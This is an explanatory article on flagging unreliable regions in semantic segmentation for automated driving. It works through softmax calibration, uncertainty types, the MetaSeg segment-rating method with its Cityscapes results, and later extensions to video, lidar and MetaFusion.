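# Flagging unreliable regions in camera segmentation for automated driving

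## How a car labels a camera image and how the labels go wrong

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or car, to every pixel of an image. Many automated driving systems apply it to their camera images, and the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, uses the resulting labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and on the road the car has no correct labels to compare them with. Researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate how likely each region's label is to be right. A monitor is the component that computes these estimates while the car drives, and a flag is the signal it sends when an estimate falls below a set threshold.

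Who can use a flag depends on who is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary by the US road safety agency, describes each level by who drives and who watches the road. At Levels 0 to 2 the person does both, even though a Level 2 system continuously steers and controls the speed. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver inside a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. The levels describe assigned roles rather than actual behavior, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under SAE's definitions. The scale excludes emergency braking and hazard warnings because neither takes over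 the driving for any length of time.

In a car with driver assistance, the person in the driver's seat must supervise, and a flag can prompt them to look up. In a driverless car, nobody on board is supervising, so the flag has to go to the planner or to a remote supervisor. NHTSA states on its website that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times, and it describes the driverless vehicles on public streets as part of testing, research and pilot programmes.

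### From pixels to planner

A camera behind the windscreen captures a street with parked cars and a person at the kerb. For each of the image's roughly two million pixels, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. With only three classes, a pixel on the person's coat might get logits of 4 for person, 2 for rider and 1 for pole. The softmax score for person is then exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.844, while rider gets 0.114 and pole gets 0.042.

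The usual next step is to give each pixel the class with the highest score, as Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) describe in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*. Connected pixels of the same class then form a segment. Rottmann and colleagues treat each segment as one object, which is a simplification because two people standing shoulder to shoulder can merge into a single segment, and a lamp post in front of a car can split the car into two segments.

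The labelled image goes to the planner. Object detection, the main alternative, draws a box around each car or pedestrian. Segmentation also marks how far the road, pavement and vegetation extend. Patel, Camarena and colleagues (2025) write in *AD-SAM* that this gives the planner the outline of a drivable path, the car's position within its lane, and room to steer round obstacles. A real vehicle may also carry radar or lidar that catches camera errors. Rottmann and colleagues leave out these extra sensors, so their error figures apply only to the camera network.

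### Ground truth, overlap and Cityscapes

Researchers score a network against ground truth, the labels that people draw by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Suppose the network marks 800 pixels as person, the real person covers 1,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 800 + 1,000 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 1,200 = 0.5. IoU ranges from 0, when a "person" segment overlaps no real person, to 1, when the two regions match exactly.

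That is the IoU of one segment, the figure that matters for judging a single region. Benchmark tables usually give an average across classes, with each class's IoU calculated from all the pixels in the test images together. The 76.27% that Patel and colleagues report for their network on the Cityscapes dataset is this kind of average. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues pointed out in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) that pooling pixels in this way gives large objects more weight. The score for the person class will barely change if a network misses a distant child completely.

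Much of the evidence on segment quality comes from Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues drove a camera car through 50 cities, most of them in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries, in spring, summer and autumn. The dataset has 5,000 finely labelled images, each of which took more than an hour and a half to label, and another 20,000 coarsely labelled ones. Scoring uses 19 of the 30 classes and leaves out the others because they are too rare. The fine images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and no city appears in more than one set.

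Two limits of the dataset affect everything built on it. The team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, and the ground truth is slightly uncertain. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% after excluding those that either had marked as unclear. In a two-megapixel image, the remaining 2% is about 40,000 pixels, more than a distant pedestrian covers. Because the images are recordings, a good score on them shows that the predicted labels match the ground truth, but not what a car would have done with those labels.

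### Four kinds of error

A false-positive segment is a predicted segment that overlaps no real object of its class, such as a shadow on the asphalt labeled "person". It can make the planner brake hard unnecessarily, risking a collision if another car is close behind.

A missed object is a real object for which the network predicted no segment. The network gives every pixel a class, so it typically labels the object's pixels as part of the surrounding road or wall. The planner may then drive the car into the object.

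Sometimes the network finds an object but gives it the wrong class. If it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the planner may predict a walking pace and pull the car out in front of the bicycle.

In the last kind of error, the segment has the right class but the wrong outline, and either extends beyond the object or misses part of it. The planner may then misjudge the gap to the object and pass too close.

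The rules for counting errors do not exactly match these categories. Under the definitions of Rottmann and colleagues, a bus labelled as a truck counts as two errors, a false-positive truck and a missed bus, while a wrong outline appears only as an IoU between 0 and 1. Unknown objects belong to classes the network was not trained to label, so it can only miss or mislabel them.

In May 2016, a driver died while using an assisted driving system. Kendall and Gal (2017) write in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that the perception system had confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggest that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that part of the image. This is plausible, but they offer it as motivation and did not test it.

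### Why a softmax score is not a probability of being right

The softmax arithmetic does not guarantee that the coat pixel's score of 0.844 means an 84% chance that the label is correct. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the output unchanged, as Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. Logits of −8, −10 and −11 give the same 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 as before. Some detectors of unknown objects treat uniformly low logits as a sign that nothing on the class list fits. If that sign is valid, softmax discards it. The scores must still sum to 1 over a fixed list that has no entry for "none of these".

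Training also biases the scores upward. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that training rewards a high score on the labelled class. Once the network gets nearly every training example right, it can still improve its training result by pushing the scores closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to do so. In the paper's tests on small photographs in 100 classes, an old 5-layer network had an average score close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. Late in the larger network's training, its error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. These networks classified whole images, but Kirscher and colleagues report that miscalibration persists in segmentation and is worst near object boundaries, in ambiguous structures and when conditions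 differ from training.

The network's scores are not calibrated. In a calibrated network, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by score and averaging the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose 900 pixels have an average score of 0.98 and 95% of them are right, while another 100 have an average score of 0.70 and 50% are right. The error is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.047, which looks small even though the second group's scores are far too high, because the first group dominates the average. In a street scene, the easy pixels, mostly road, building and sky, have the same effect.

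The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number and never changes which class scores highest. The number is chosen on held-out images to make the scores match the accuracy more closely. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective, but they assumed that the held-out and test images come from the same source, which may not be true for a car. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that calibration deteriorates significantly under domain shift, when driving conditions differ from the training data because of fog, night or a different country, for example. Temperature scaling is therefore least effective in the conditions where a driver or planner most needs a warning.

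### Ambiguous pictures and missing knowledge

A network can have two kinds of uncertainty, known as aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when an image does not contain enough information to determine the right label. In Kendall and Gal's model, it appeared along object outlines and on things far from the camera. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes part of it to mistakes by the people who draw the labels. These mistakes cluster at edges, such as the one between pavement and road, and give the network contradictory examples to learn from. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training images contained too few examples of what the image shows. In one of Kendall and Gal's street scenes, the network failed to mark a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rose there while aleatoric uncertainty did not. More training data can reduce epistemic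 uncertainty, but not the uncertainty caused by a blurred outline.

One way to separate them is to run the same image through several versions of the network and compare the outputs. The versions can be separately trained copies, or one network with random parts switched off on each pass. Suppose two versions both score a pixel 0.5 for person and 0.5 for pole, while on another pixel one version scores person at 1 and the other scores pole at 1. The average is an even split for both pixels, but the first pixel is ambiguous, whereas the versions disagree about the second, as happens when training did not settle which label is right.

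Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, set out the usual formula for splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of scores is. In bits, entropy is 0 when one class has the whole score and 1 when two classes split it evenly. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average output. The aleatoric part is the average of the individual outputs' entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder. The ambiguous pixel and the contradictory pixel both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but it is all aleatoric in the first and all epistemic in the second.

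Real networks rarely separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cleanly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) covered a wide range of methods and found none that separated them in practice. Christensen and colleagues trained 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images. The measure recommended in theory for a task beat its rival in most cases, and separately trained copies of a network did best. But the epistemic part was often far smaller than the aleatoric part, so the total added little information to the aleatoric part alone. There is even less evidence for street scenes. *ValUES* (2024) included tests on Cityscapes and video game images, but simulated ambiguity by flipping labels at random. Christensen and colleagues call this a poor simulation because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce it. The two terms are useful for thinking about causes, but a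 monitor that is said to identify the cause of a particular error deserves some suspicion.

### One estimate per segment

A planner cannot act on a separate uncertainty value for each of two million pixels. A single pixel is too small to justify braking, and high values form thin bands along outlines throughout the image, even around correctly labeled segments.

A single uncertainty score for the whole image fails in the opposite way, by hiding small unreliable regions. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) shows that the default method, a plain average over all pixels, can give the same score to faint uncertainty across the whole image and strong uncertainty in a small patch. If a distant person covers 2,000 of two million pixels and the uncertainty on those pixels rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the image's average rises by only 0.0008. Guarino and colleagues compared methods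 on ten datasets, one of which paired a network trained on video-game streets with real Cityscapes images. Methods that account for the spatial pattern of uncertainty beat the plain average, though no single method was best on every dataset.

They still want one number per image because a specialist has to review the image even if a method rejects only part of the segmentation. That reasoning is persuasive for a hospital, but a moving car has no specialist to review its images. Whether it should brake, steer around something or carry on depends on where the problem is and what the object is supposed to be.

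Rottmann and colleagues argue that segments, the connected regions of a labeled image, are often more relevant in practice than pixels. Their MetaSeg method rates each segment from the network's own output. A segment quality estimate is a prediction, made without ground truth, of how well a segment matches reality. It can't flag an object the network missed, because a missed object has no segment to rate.

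To test such estimates, researchers commonly report the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct case. Two wrong segments and three right ones make six pairs, and if the detector rates the wrong segment as more suspicious in five of them, the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% on average. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be high even when the detector's scores are poorly calibrated. Halving all the scores, for example, would leave it unchanged.

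It also doesn't account for how rare errors are, and a driver would quickly notice the resulting false alarms. If a threshold flags 90% of wrong segments and 10% of right ones, on a road where 50 segments in every 1,000 are wrong, the monitor raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about two flags in three are false alarms.

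## MetaSeg: rating each segment from the network's own output

MetaSeg measures how spread out the class scores are at each pixel, reduces each segment to a short list of numbers, and passes the list to a small statistical model that rates the segment. Developers fit that model beforehand on images with ground truth. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal, Leipzig University and Volkswagen presented the method in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018). Volkswagen funded part of the research.

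The statistical model can perform two tasks. Meta classification predicts whether a segment overlaps any real object of its class, i.e. whether its IoU is above 0. Meta regression predicts the IoU value. Neither requires changes to the segmentation network or extra passes through it.

### From pixel scores to 15 measurements

MetaSeg starts with two dispersion measures, numbers that express how spread out the softmax output is at a pixel. For a pixel with scores p₁ to p_q over q classes, the normalised entropy is

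E = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_q log p_q) / log q

Dividing by log q sets the maximum of E at 1, which it reaches when all classes share the score equally. The probability difference is

D = 1 − (highest score) + (second-highest score)

D also runs from 0 to 1. Despite its name, it is high when the two leading classes are close together.

Suppose again that the only classes are person, rider and pole. A confident pixel with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has D = 1 − 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.05 and E = 0.14. A doubtful pixel with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 has D = 0.95 and E = 0.92.

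With more classes, such as the 19 in Cityscapes, the two measures can disagree. If a pixel's score is split evenly between person and rider, D is 1, but E is only log 2 / log 19 = 0.24, because the other 17 classes have been ruled out. For a monitor, this pixel is maximally doubtful because the network scores both labels equally. That may be why D followed segment quality more closely than E in the experiments, though Rottmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

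MetaSeg then averages the dispersion D over the segment. Because dispersion is usually high along outlines, it treats the boundary separately. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same segment, and otherwise to the boundary. A square segment of 10 by 10 pixels has 64 interior pixels and 36 boundary pixels. If D is 0.05 at every interior pixel and 0.95 at every boundary pixel, the segment's mean is (64 × 0.05 + 36 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.374. Another square with a D of 0.374 at every pixel has the same overall mean. The interior means, 0.05 and 0.374, distinguish the first square, which is uncertain only at its boundary, from the second, which is uncertain throughout.

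MetaSeg also measures shape, because wrong segments tend to be ragged. It divides a segment's size by its number of boundary pixels, which gives 100 / 36 = 2.78 for the square. Thin or frayed segments get lower values. The complete list has five measurements each for entropy, probability difference and size. The table gives their correlations with segment quality for the stronger and the weaker of the two networks tested. A correlation near −1 means quality falls steadily as the measurement rises.

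| Measurement | Whole segment | Interior | Boundary | Whole, relative to boundary | Interior, relative to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | −0.70 / −0.70 | −0.72 / −0.70 | −0.44 / −0.42 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.43 |
| Mean probability difference | −0.85 / −0.85 | −0.85 / −0.82 | −0.60 / −0.52 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.35 |
| Size in pixels | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.71 |

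The relative sizes are the whole or interior size divided by the boundary size. The relative dispersions are the mean dispersions multiplied by those ratios. Some of the 15 measurements are redundant. For example, the whole size is the interior size plus the boundary size, and the two relative sizes always differ by exactly 1, which is why their correlations are identical. Similar identities hold for the relative dispersions, so a linear model has only 11 independent measurements to use. The model also receives the segment's average softmax score for each of the 19 classes.

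### Adjusted IoU

A single segment can have a low IoU even when the prediction is good. Suppose a real car covers 1,000 pixels, and the network wrongly labels a 50-pixel stripe across it as pole. The stripe splits the predicted car into two segments, of 700 and 250 pixels. Every pixel in the smaller segment is correct, yet its IoU is only 250 / 1,000 = 0.25.

The adjusted IoU leaves out the parts of the real object that other predicted segments of the same class already cover:

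adjusted IoU = |k ∩ K| / |k ∪ (K \ Q)|

Here k is the predicted segment, K is the real region of the same class that it touches, Q is the area of the other predicted segments of that class touching K, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The smaller piece of the car now scores 250 / (1,000 − 700) = 0.83 and the larger one 700 / (1,000 − 250) = 0.93, both still below 1 because of the missing stripe.

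The adjustment never lowers a value, and it gives 0 exactly when the ordinary IoU is 0, so it doesn't affect meta classification. But it makes meta regression look slightly better. On the two networks, the model explained 75.0% and 81.5% of the variation in adjusted IoU, compared with 72.8% and 79.6% for ordinary IoU.

### The two rating models

For meta classification, Rottmann and colleagues used logistic regression. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a number τ between 0 and 1 with the function τ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum)). τ is the estimated probability that the segment overlaps a real object. With y = 1 for segments that do and y = 0 for false-positive segments, the standard procedure chooses the weights that minimise

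Σ [−y log τ − (1 − y) log(1 − τ)] + λ Σ |w|

where the first sum runs over the segments and the second over the weights w. A false-positive segment with τ = 0.2 adds −log 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss. A correct segment with the same τ adds −log 0.2 = 1.61. The equation in the 2018 paper has 1 − log τ in place of log(1 − τ), which looks like a misprint. Taken literally, it would let the loss for a false-positive segment fall without limit as τ approached 0.

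The last term penalises large weights and pushes unhelpful ones to exactly 0. As λ falls, measurements enter the model one after another, which let the researchers see which ones mattered. The interior mean of D entered first and by itself outperformed the mean entropy of the whole segment. Adding the boundary mean of D and the class scores clearly improved the results again, while the remaining measurements added little. The penalty was useful mainly for this inspection, because the model did equally well without it.

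For meta regression, MetaSeg uses ordinary linear regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error in the predicted IoU. The prediction can fall below 0 or above 1, so a monitor would have to clip it to that range.

### Results on 500 street scenes

The tests used the 500 validation images of Cityscapes and two versions of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network. The versions were Xception65, which is powerful and intended for servers, and MobilenetV2, which is small and fast enough for mobile devices. To widen the performance gap between them, the researchers gave Xception65 its best settings and MobilenetV2 its worst. The average IoU across classes was 79.7% for Xception65 and 61.9% for MobilenetV2. The researchers then fitted the rating models on half the data and tested them on the other half, repeating this ten times with different random splits.

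| | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all measurements | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| AUROC, mean entropy only | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, all measurements | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy, mean entropy only | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, accepting every segment | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| R², all measurements | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| R², mean entropy only | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| Standard deviation of the IoU error | 0.182 | 0.130 |

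MetaSeg's AUROC is about 10 points higher than entropy's for both networks. Entropy is a natural baseline because it is the usual measure of uncertainty, and the comparison is fair because both rankings come from the same softmax output. The accuracy result is less impressive, since a monitor that accepted every segment from Xception65 would be right 74.9% of the time, only 7 points less than MetaSeg.

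R² is the share of the variation in IoU that the regression explains. At an R² of 75.0%, the regression's errors have a standard deviation of 0.182, about half the 0.36 that would result from always guessing the average IoU. The prediction is still coarse for a single segment, since a predicted IoU of 0.6 could easily belong to a segment with a true IoU of 0.4 or 0.8.

Meta regression worked better on MobilenetV2, the weaker network, than on Xception65, possibly because MobilenetV2's errors show more in the shape of its segments. Relative segment size correlates with quality at 0.71 for MobilenetV2 and 0.51 for Xception65. A network can therefore have a high R² and still segment the street poorly, if its many mistakes are easy to spot.

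For street scenes, the AUROC is 87.7%. The abstract's highest figures, an AUROC of "up to 91.55%" and an R² of 84.15%, come from a separate test on brain scans. Those images have far fewer classes, and only about one segment in eight was a false positive.

### What a monitor would catch in one image

Xception65 produced 45,194 segments with at least one interior pixel, and 11,331 of them overlapped no real object of their class. MetaSeg detected 6,851 (60%) of these false positives and missed the other 4,480, or about nine per image.

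Rottmann and colleagues do not give the number of false alarms, but it can be calculated from the accuracy and the number of missed segments. An accuracy of 81.9% means about 18.1% of the 45,194 ratings, or roughly 8,180, were wrong. Subtracting the 4,480 missed segments leaves about 3,700 correct segments that MetaSeg wrongly flagged, or seven per image. The next table shows the same calculation for both networks, rounded to whole segments.

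| Average per image | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segments rated | 90 | 85 |
| False-positive segments | 23 | 35 |
| False-positive segments caught | 14 | 30 |
| False-positive segments missed | 9 | 5 |
| Correct segments wrongly flagged | 7 | 12 |

With Xception65, the monitor would raise about 21 flags per image, a third of them false. A camera delivers many images per second, so no driver could check all the flags, and if the planner braked for each one, the car could not drive.

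Raising the threshold catches more false positives but can also cause more false alarms. Suppose three false-positive segments have τ values of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.60, and three correct segments have 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. A monitor that flags everything below 0.5 catches two of the three false positives and raises no false alarms. Moving the threshold to 0.65 catches all three but also flags a correct segment. The right threshold depends on how serious each error is. If τ is calibrated and missing a false positive is four times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag everything below 0.8, because at that value a 20% chance of missing a false positive is as bad as an 80% chance of a false alarm.

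### What the score leaves out

Meta classification counts a segment as correct if even one pixel overlaps a real object of its class. A 2,000-pixel "person" segment that overlaps a pedestrian's sleeve but otherwise covers a wall therefore counts as correct. Meta regression handles this case better because it predicts the segment's IoU, and an accurate prediction would be close to 0.

The AUROC also counts every segment equally, whatever its size, class or distance from the car. A false patch of vegetation measuring 3 by 3 pixels, the smallest segment with an interior, affects it as much as a false pedestrian in the middle of the lane. Rottmann and Schubert (2019), in *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating for the Semantic Segmentation*, extended MetaSeg and found that the five size measurements, without any dispersion measures, reached an AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 87.4% for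 the full set. Much of the headline result could therefore come from recognising small or ragged fragments, the false positives that least warrant braking. The 2018 results include no separate AUROC for people, or for segments large enough to matter.

The tests leave out the smallest fragments, which have no interior. According to Rottmann and Schubert, MobilenetV2 predicted 53,424 segments in the 500 images, and only 42,261 had an interior. A real monitor would need some other rule to flag, accept or ignore the remaining 21%, about 22 per image.

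The rating model was also tested on data very similar to the data used to fit it. Both sets came from the same camera car and the same cities, in similar weather. In a later review, Rottmann and colleagues describe splitting the data by segment rather than by image, so segments from one photograph could end up in both sets. We can't tell from the 2018 figures or the review how the model would perform in fog or at night.

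When MetaSeg is used in a car, I would worry most about the segmentation network's confident mistakes. MetaSeg can only use uncertainty in the softmax output or evidence from the segment's shape. If the network labels a large, compact patch of shadow as "car" with scores near 1, every measurement looks normal and MetaSeg doesn't flag the segment.

### Nested crops and laser scans

A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, and a network's output changes when the picture is enlarged. Rottmann and Schubert therefore cut 15 nested crops from each image, all with the same centre and each slightly smaller than the last. They enlarged the crops to full size, ran them and the original image through MobilenetV2, shrank the crops' outputs back and blended all 16 outputs. This enlarged objects near the centre of the image, which are usually far down the road. In the central section, the IoU for the person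 class rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, but over the whole image the IoU for trucks fell from 66.6% to 64.2%.

The crops also supply new measurements, because the dispersion at a pixel can vary from crop to crop. These and a few others, such as the segment's position in the image, expanded the list from 15 measurements to 42. On the blended predictions, the original list gave an AUROC of 85.2% and the longer one 87.4%. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised the AUROC to 89.9%. R² rose from 79.1% to 81.7% with the longer list, then to 84.8% with a neural network.

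About half the gain thus came from a more flexible rating model, which takes almost no computation to run. The variation between crops contributed only 0.3 points of AUROC. Processing sixteen pictures per frame is a lot of work for so small a gain, even though Rottmann and Schubert expect parallel processing to keep the increase in running time below sixteenfold. The better segmentation of distant objects is a stronger reason to use the crops than the better ratings.

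The same approach works on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Colling, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation*, projected each cloud onto a flat 360-degree image and used neighbouring points to fill the gaps, so that they could find connected segments and average the dispersion over each one as before. They added the sensor's own measurements, including each point's distance and reflection strength, and used boosted decision trees as the rating model. These are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

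Across two datasets of recorded drives and three lidar networks, the best AUROC was 91.2% and the best R² was 66.7%. Colling and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 74.4%. This measure is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over thresholds, and unlike AUROC, it falls when errors are rare. These results can't be compared directly with the camera results because the sensor and data differ, but the experiment shows that MetaSeg needs little more than class scores and connected regions.

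### Following segments through video

In video from a car's camera, false segments often flicker from one frame to the next. In *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019) gave the rating model a segment's recent history as well as its current measurements. This requires matching each segment to its counterpart in the next frame.

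Their tracking method handles the largest segments first and works in five steps:

1. It treats segments of the same class as one if they lie less than 10 pixels apart.
2. It shifts each segment from the previous frame by its latest movement and looks for an overlapping segment of the same class in the new frame. If a pedestrian's centre moved from column 400 to column 412, the method looks around column 424. When no segment overlaps enough, it can accept one whose position and movement are close to those expected.
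3. It compares the remaining segments with the previous frame without any shift.
4. For segments that vanished for a few frames, perhaps behind a parked van, it fits a straight line through their earlier positions and looks near the place where the line leads.
5. It gives every segment still unmatched a new identity.

The rating model then receives the same single-frame measurements from the current frame and up to ten earlier ones. Maag and colleagues did not add a specific measure of flicker, so the model has to learn such patterns from these measurements.

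One test used VIPER, a collection of labelled video from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, limited to daytime scenes without rain. Boosted trees gave the best results, an AUROC of 86.0% and an R² of 85.8%. The second test used KITTI, recordings of real streets in Karlsruhe, where the best AUROC was 88.7% and the best R² was 87.5%.

Maag and colleagues report a total improvement of 5.04 points of AUROC and 5.63 points of R² over a linear model using one frame. The improved version used both earlier frames and a better model. The VIPER results roughly separate the two effects, if the stated gain refers to that dataset, as the numbers suggest. Single-frame logistic regression would then have had an AUROC of about 81.0%. Adding earlier frames raised it to 83.4%, and switching to boosted trees raised it to 86.0%, so each change accounts for about half of the AUROC gain.

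Earlier frames helped less on KITTI's real street scenes. Logistic regression with human-made labels did best with a single frame, and so did the neural network for meta regression. The neural network for meta classification improved with earlier frames but still performed worse than boosted trees. The reason may be scarce data, since only 142 of the 12,223 KITTI images had human-made labels, which yielded 4,877 segments. The models began to overfit as more earlier frames were added.

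Short lifetimes are another obstacle. In the VIPER videos, segments lasted 4.4 frames on average, while those with at least 1,000 interior pixels lasted 19.9, so a long history is available mainly for large segments. A small segment that has just appeared, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, has no history when a rating is most important for planning.

Because labels were scarce, Maag and colleagues used the stronger Xception65 network to label the KITTI images, then fitted the rating model for MobilenetV2 to those labels. Tested against human-made labels, boosted trees reached an R² of 86.9%, compared with 87.0% when fitted to human-made labels. Meta classification fell further, from 88.7% to 86.4% AUROC. A manufacturer could use this method to fit a monitor to large amounts of unlabelled video, though the monitor would also learn to rate mistakes shared by the two networks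 as correct.

### Learned error prediction in 2026

One way to catch confident mistakes is to predict errors from the image instead of the softmax output. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained a second network to do this. It receives the same image as the first network and learns from held-out examples where that network succeeds or fails. In principle, it could learn that low sun on wet asphalt causes errors even when the first network's scores are high.

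For segmentation, though, MetaErr predicts one IoU for the whole image, so a planner can't use it to locate the problem. The Cityscapes test, described in a supplement, used a basic segmentation network trained for only ten passes through the data. MetaErr ranked images better than chance and better than one established uncertainty measure, but the results are shown only as curves.

The main experiments are on classifying small photographs, and their results need an explanation before anyone relies on them. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the first network labelled 64.08% of the images correctly. If a monitor discards the most suspicious 10%, the accuracy on the rest can be at most 64.08 / 0.9 = 71.2%, which requires every discarded image to be an error. Totakura and Chakraborty report 71.17% for MetaErr, which would be almost perfect error detection. For MetaErr combined with the softmax score,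 they report 72.19%, which is above the maximum. The stated standard deviations of about 0.3 points are too small to explain the excess, and several results on the other two datasets also exceed their limits.

Better pixel-level uncertainty estimates could also help, since MetaSeg can average any such measure over a segment. *A Critical Synthesis* gives an idea of the trade-offs.

In the Cityscapes tests of *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a single network took 59 milliseconds per image and flagged 76% of its wrong predictions as uncertain. An ensemble flagged 92% but took 315 milliseconds. Repeated passes with random parts of the network switched off took 656 milliseconds and flagged only 80%. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than four metres in 315 milliseconds and about nine in 656. These figures are for pixels,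 so they don't show how much rating whole segments would help.

The most direct re-test of MetaSeg is *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, published by Kang, Zhang and colleagues in October 2026. They fitted an adapted version of MetaSeg to 300 Cityscapes images for each of three segmentation networks, then tested it on separate images, including a second dataset with fog, night, rain and snow. They asked how many of the remaining segments are false positives if a system discards the most suspicious 10% of segments in each image.

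Whether MetaSeg does better depends on the method it is compared with. Kang and colleagues also built a plain logistic model that predicts failure from a segment's size, shape, class and softmax scores. Across all the networks and groups of images, MetaSeg showed no established advantage over ranking segments by this model's failure probability. On 200 separate Cityscapes images with one of the networks, for example, MetaSeg had a slightly higher AUROC (84.2% against 83.8%), but slightly more of the segments it kept were false positives (24.7% against 24.5%).

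MetaSeg beat a ranking by entropy in all 12 comparisons, but that ranking is a weak baseline because it keeps segments that are almost certain to be wrong. Kang and colleagues computed the entropy from the plain model's failure probability, so it measures how uncertain that model's prediction is and differs from the 2018 entropy. A segment with a 99% probability of failure has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the ranking keeps it, while a segment at 50% has 1 bit and is removed first.

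The plain model is close to MetaSeg in design, so the result does not discredit rating segments by their scores and shape. It suggests that the choice of measurements matters less than the 2018 comparison with entropy implied. Kang and colleagues found more to gain from improving the model that combines the measurements. When they gave all 37 of the plain model's inputs to boosted trees or a flexible form of logistic regression, the prediction of failures on Cityscapes improved for all three networks. In the nested-crop and video tests, about half of each gain also came from a better rating model. A developer who already has a failure probability for each segment would probably gain more by refitting it with boosted trees than by adding MetaSeg's rating.

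## MetaFusion: finding pedestrians the network missed

Because MetaSeg rates only predicted segments, a pedestrian labelled as road can affect only the rating of the surrounding road segment. Suppose that segment has 500,000 pixels, of which 500 show the pedestrian. The probability difference D, one of MetaSeg's dispersion measures, is 0.9 on those 500 pixels and 0.02 on the rest. The segment's average is then

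(499,500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.9) / 500,000 = 0.0209

Without the pedestrian it would be 0.02, and no useful threshold could separate the two values. A high rating would also be correct, because 99.9% of the segment is road.

In *MetaFusion*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) therefore look for missed people before rating anything. They label each image a second time with a rule that favours rare classes, then use a version of MetaSeg to discard the false alarms this rule creates.

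### Dividing by how common a class is

Networks overlook people partly because people take up little of the training data. Chan (2022), in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*, explains that a network learns how often each class appears, which biases it towards common classes. In Cityscapes, road pixels outnumber person pixels by about 25 to 1.

The usual rule, which statisticians call the Bayes rule, gives each pixel the class k with the highest softmax score p(k|x), where x is the image. If the scores are accurate, this minimises the expected number of wrong pixels. The maximum-likelihood rule instead picks the class with the highest value of

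p(k|x) / p(k)

Here p(k) is the prior, the share of training images in which that pixel position belongs to class k. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio is proportional to p(x|k), the likelihood of seeing this image if the pixel belonged to class k, so the ratio no longer depends on how common the class is.

The two rules can disagree about a pixel that looks mostly like road:

| Class | Softmax score | Prior | Score divided by prior |
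|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Person | 0.03 | 0.0022 | 13.6 |
| Information sign | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 3.0 |

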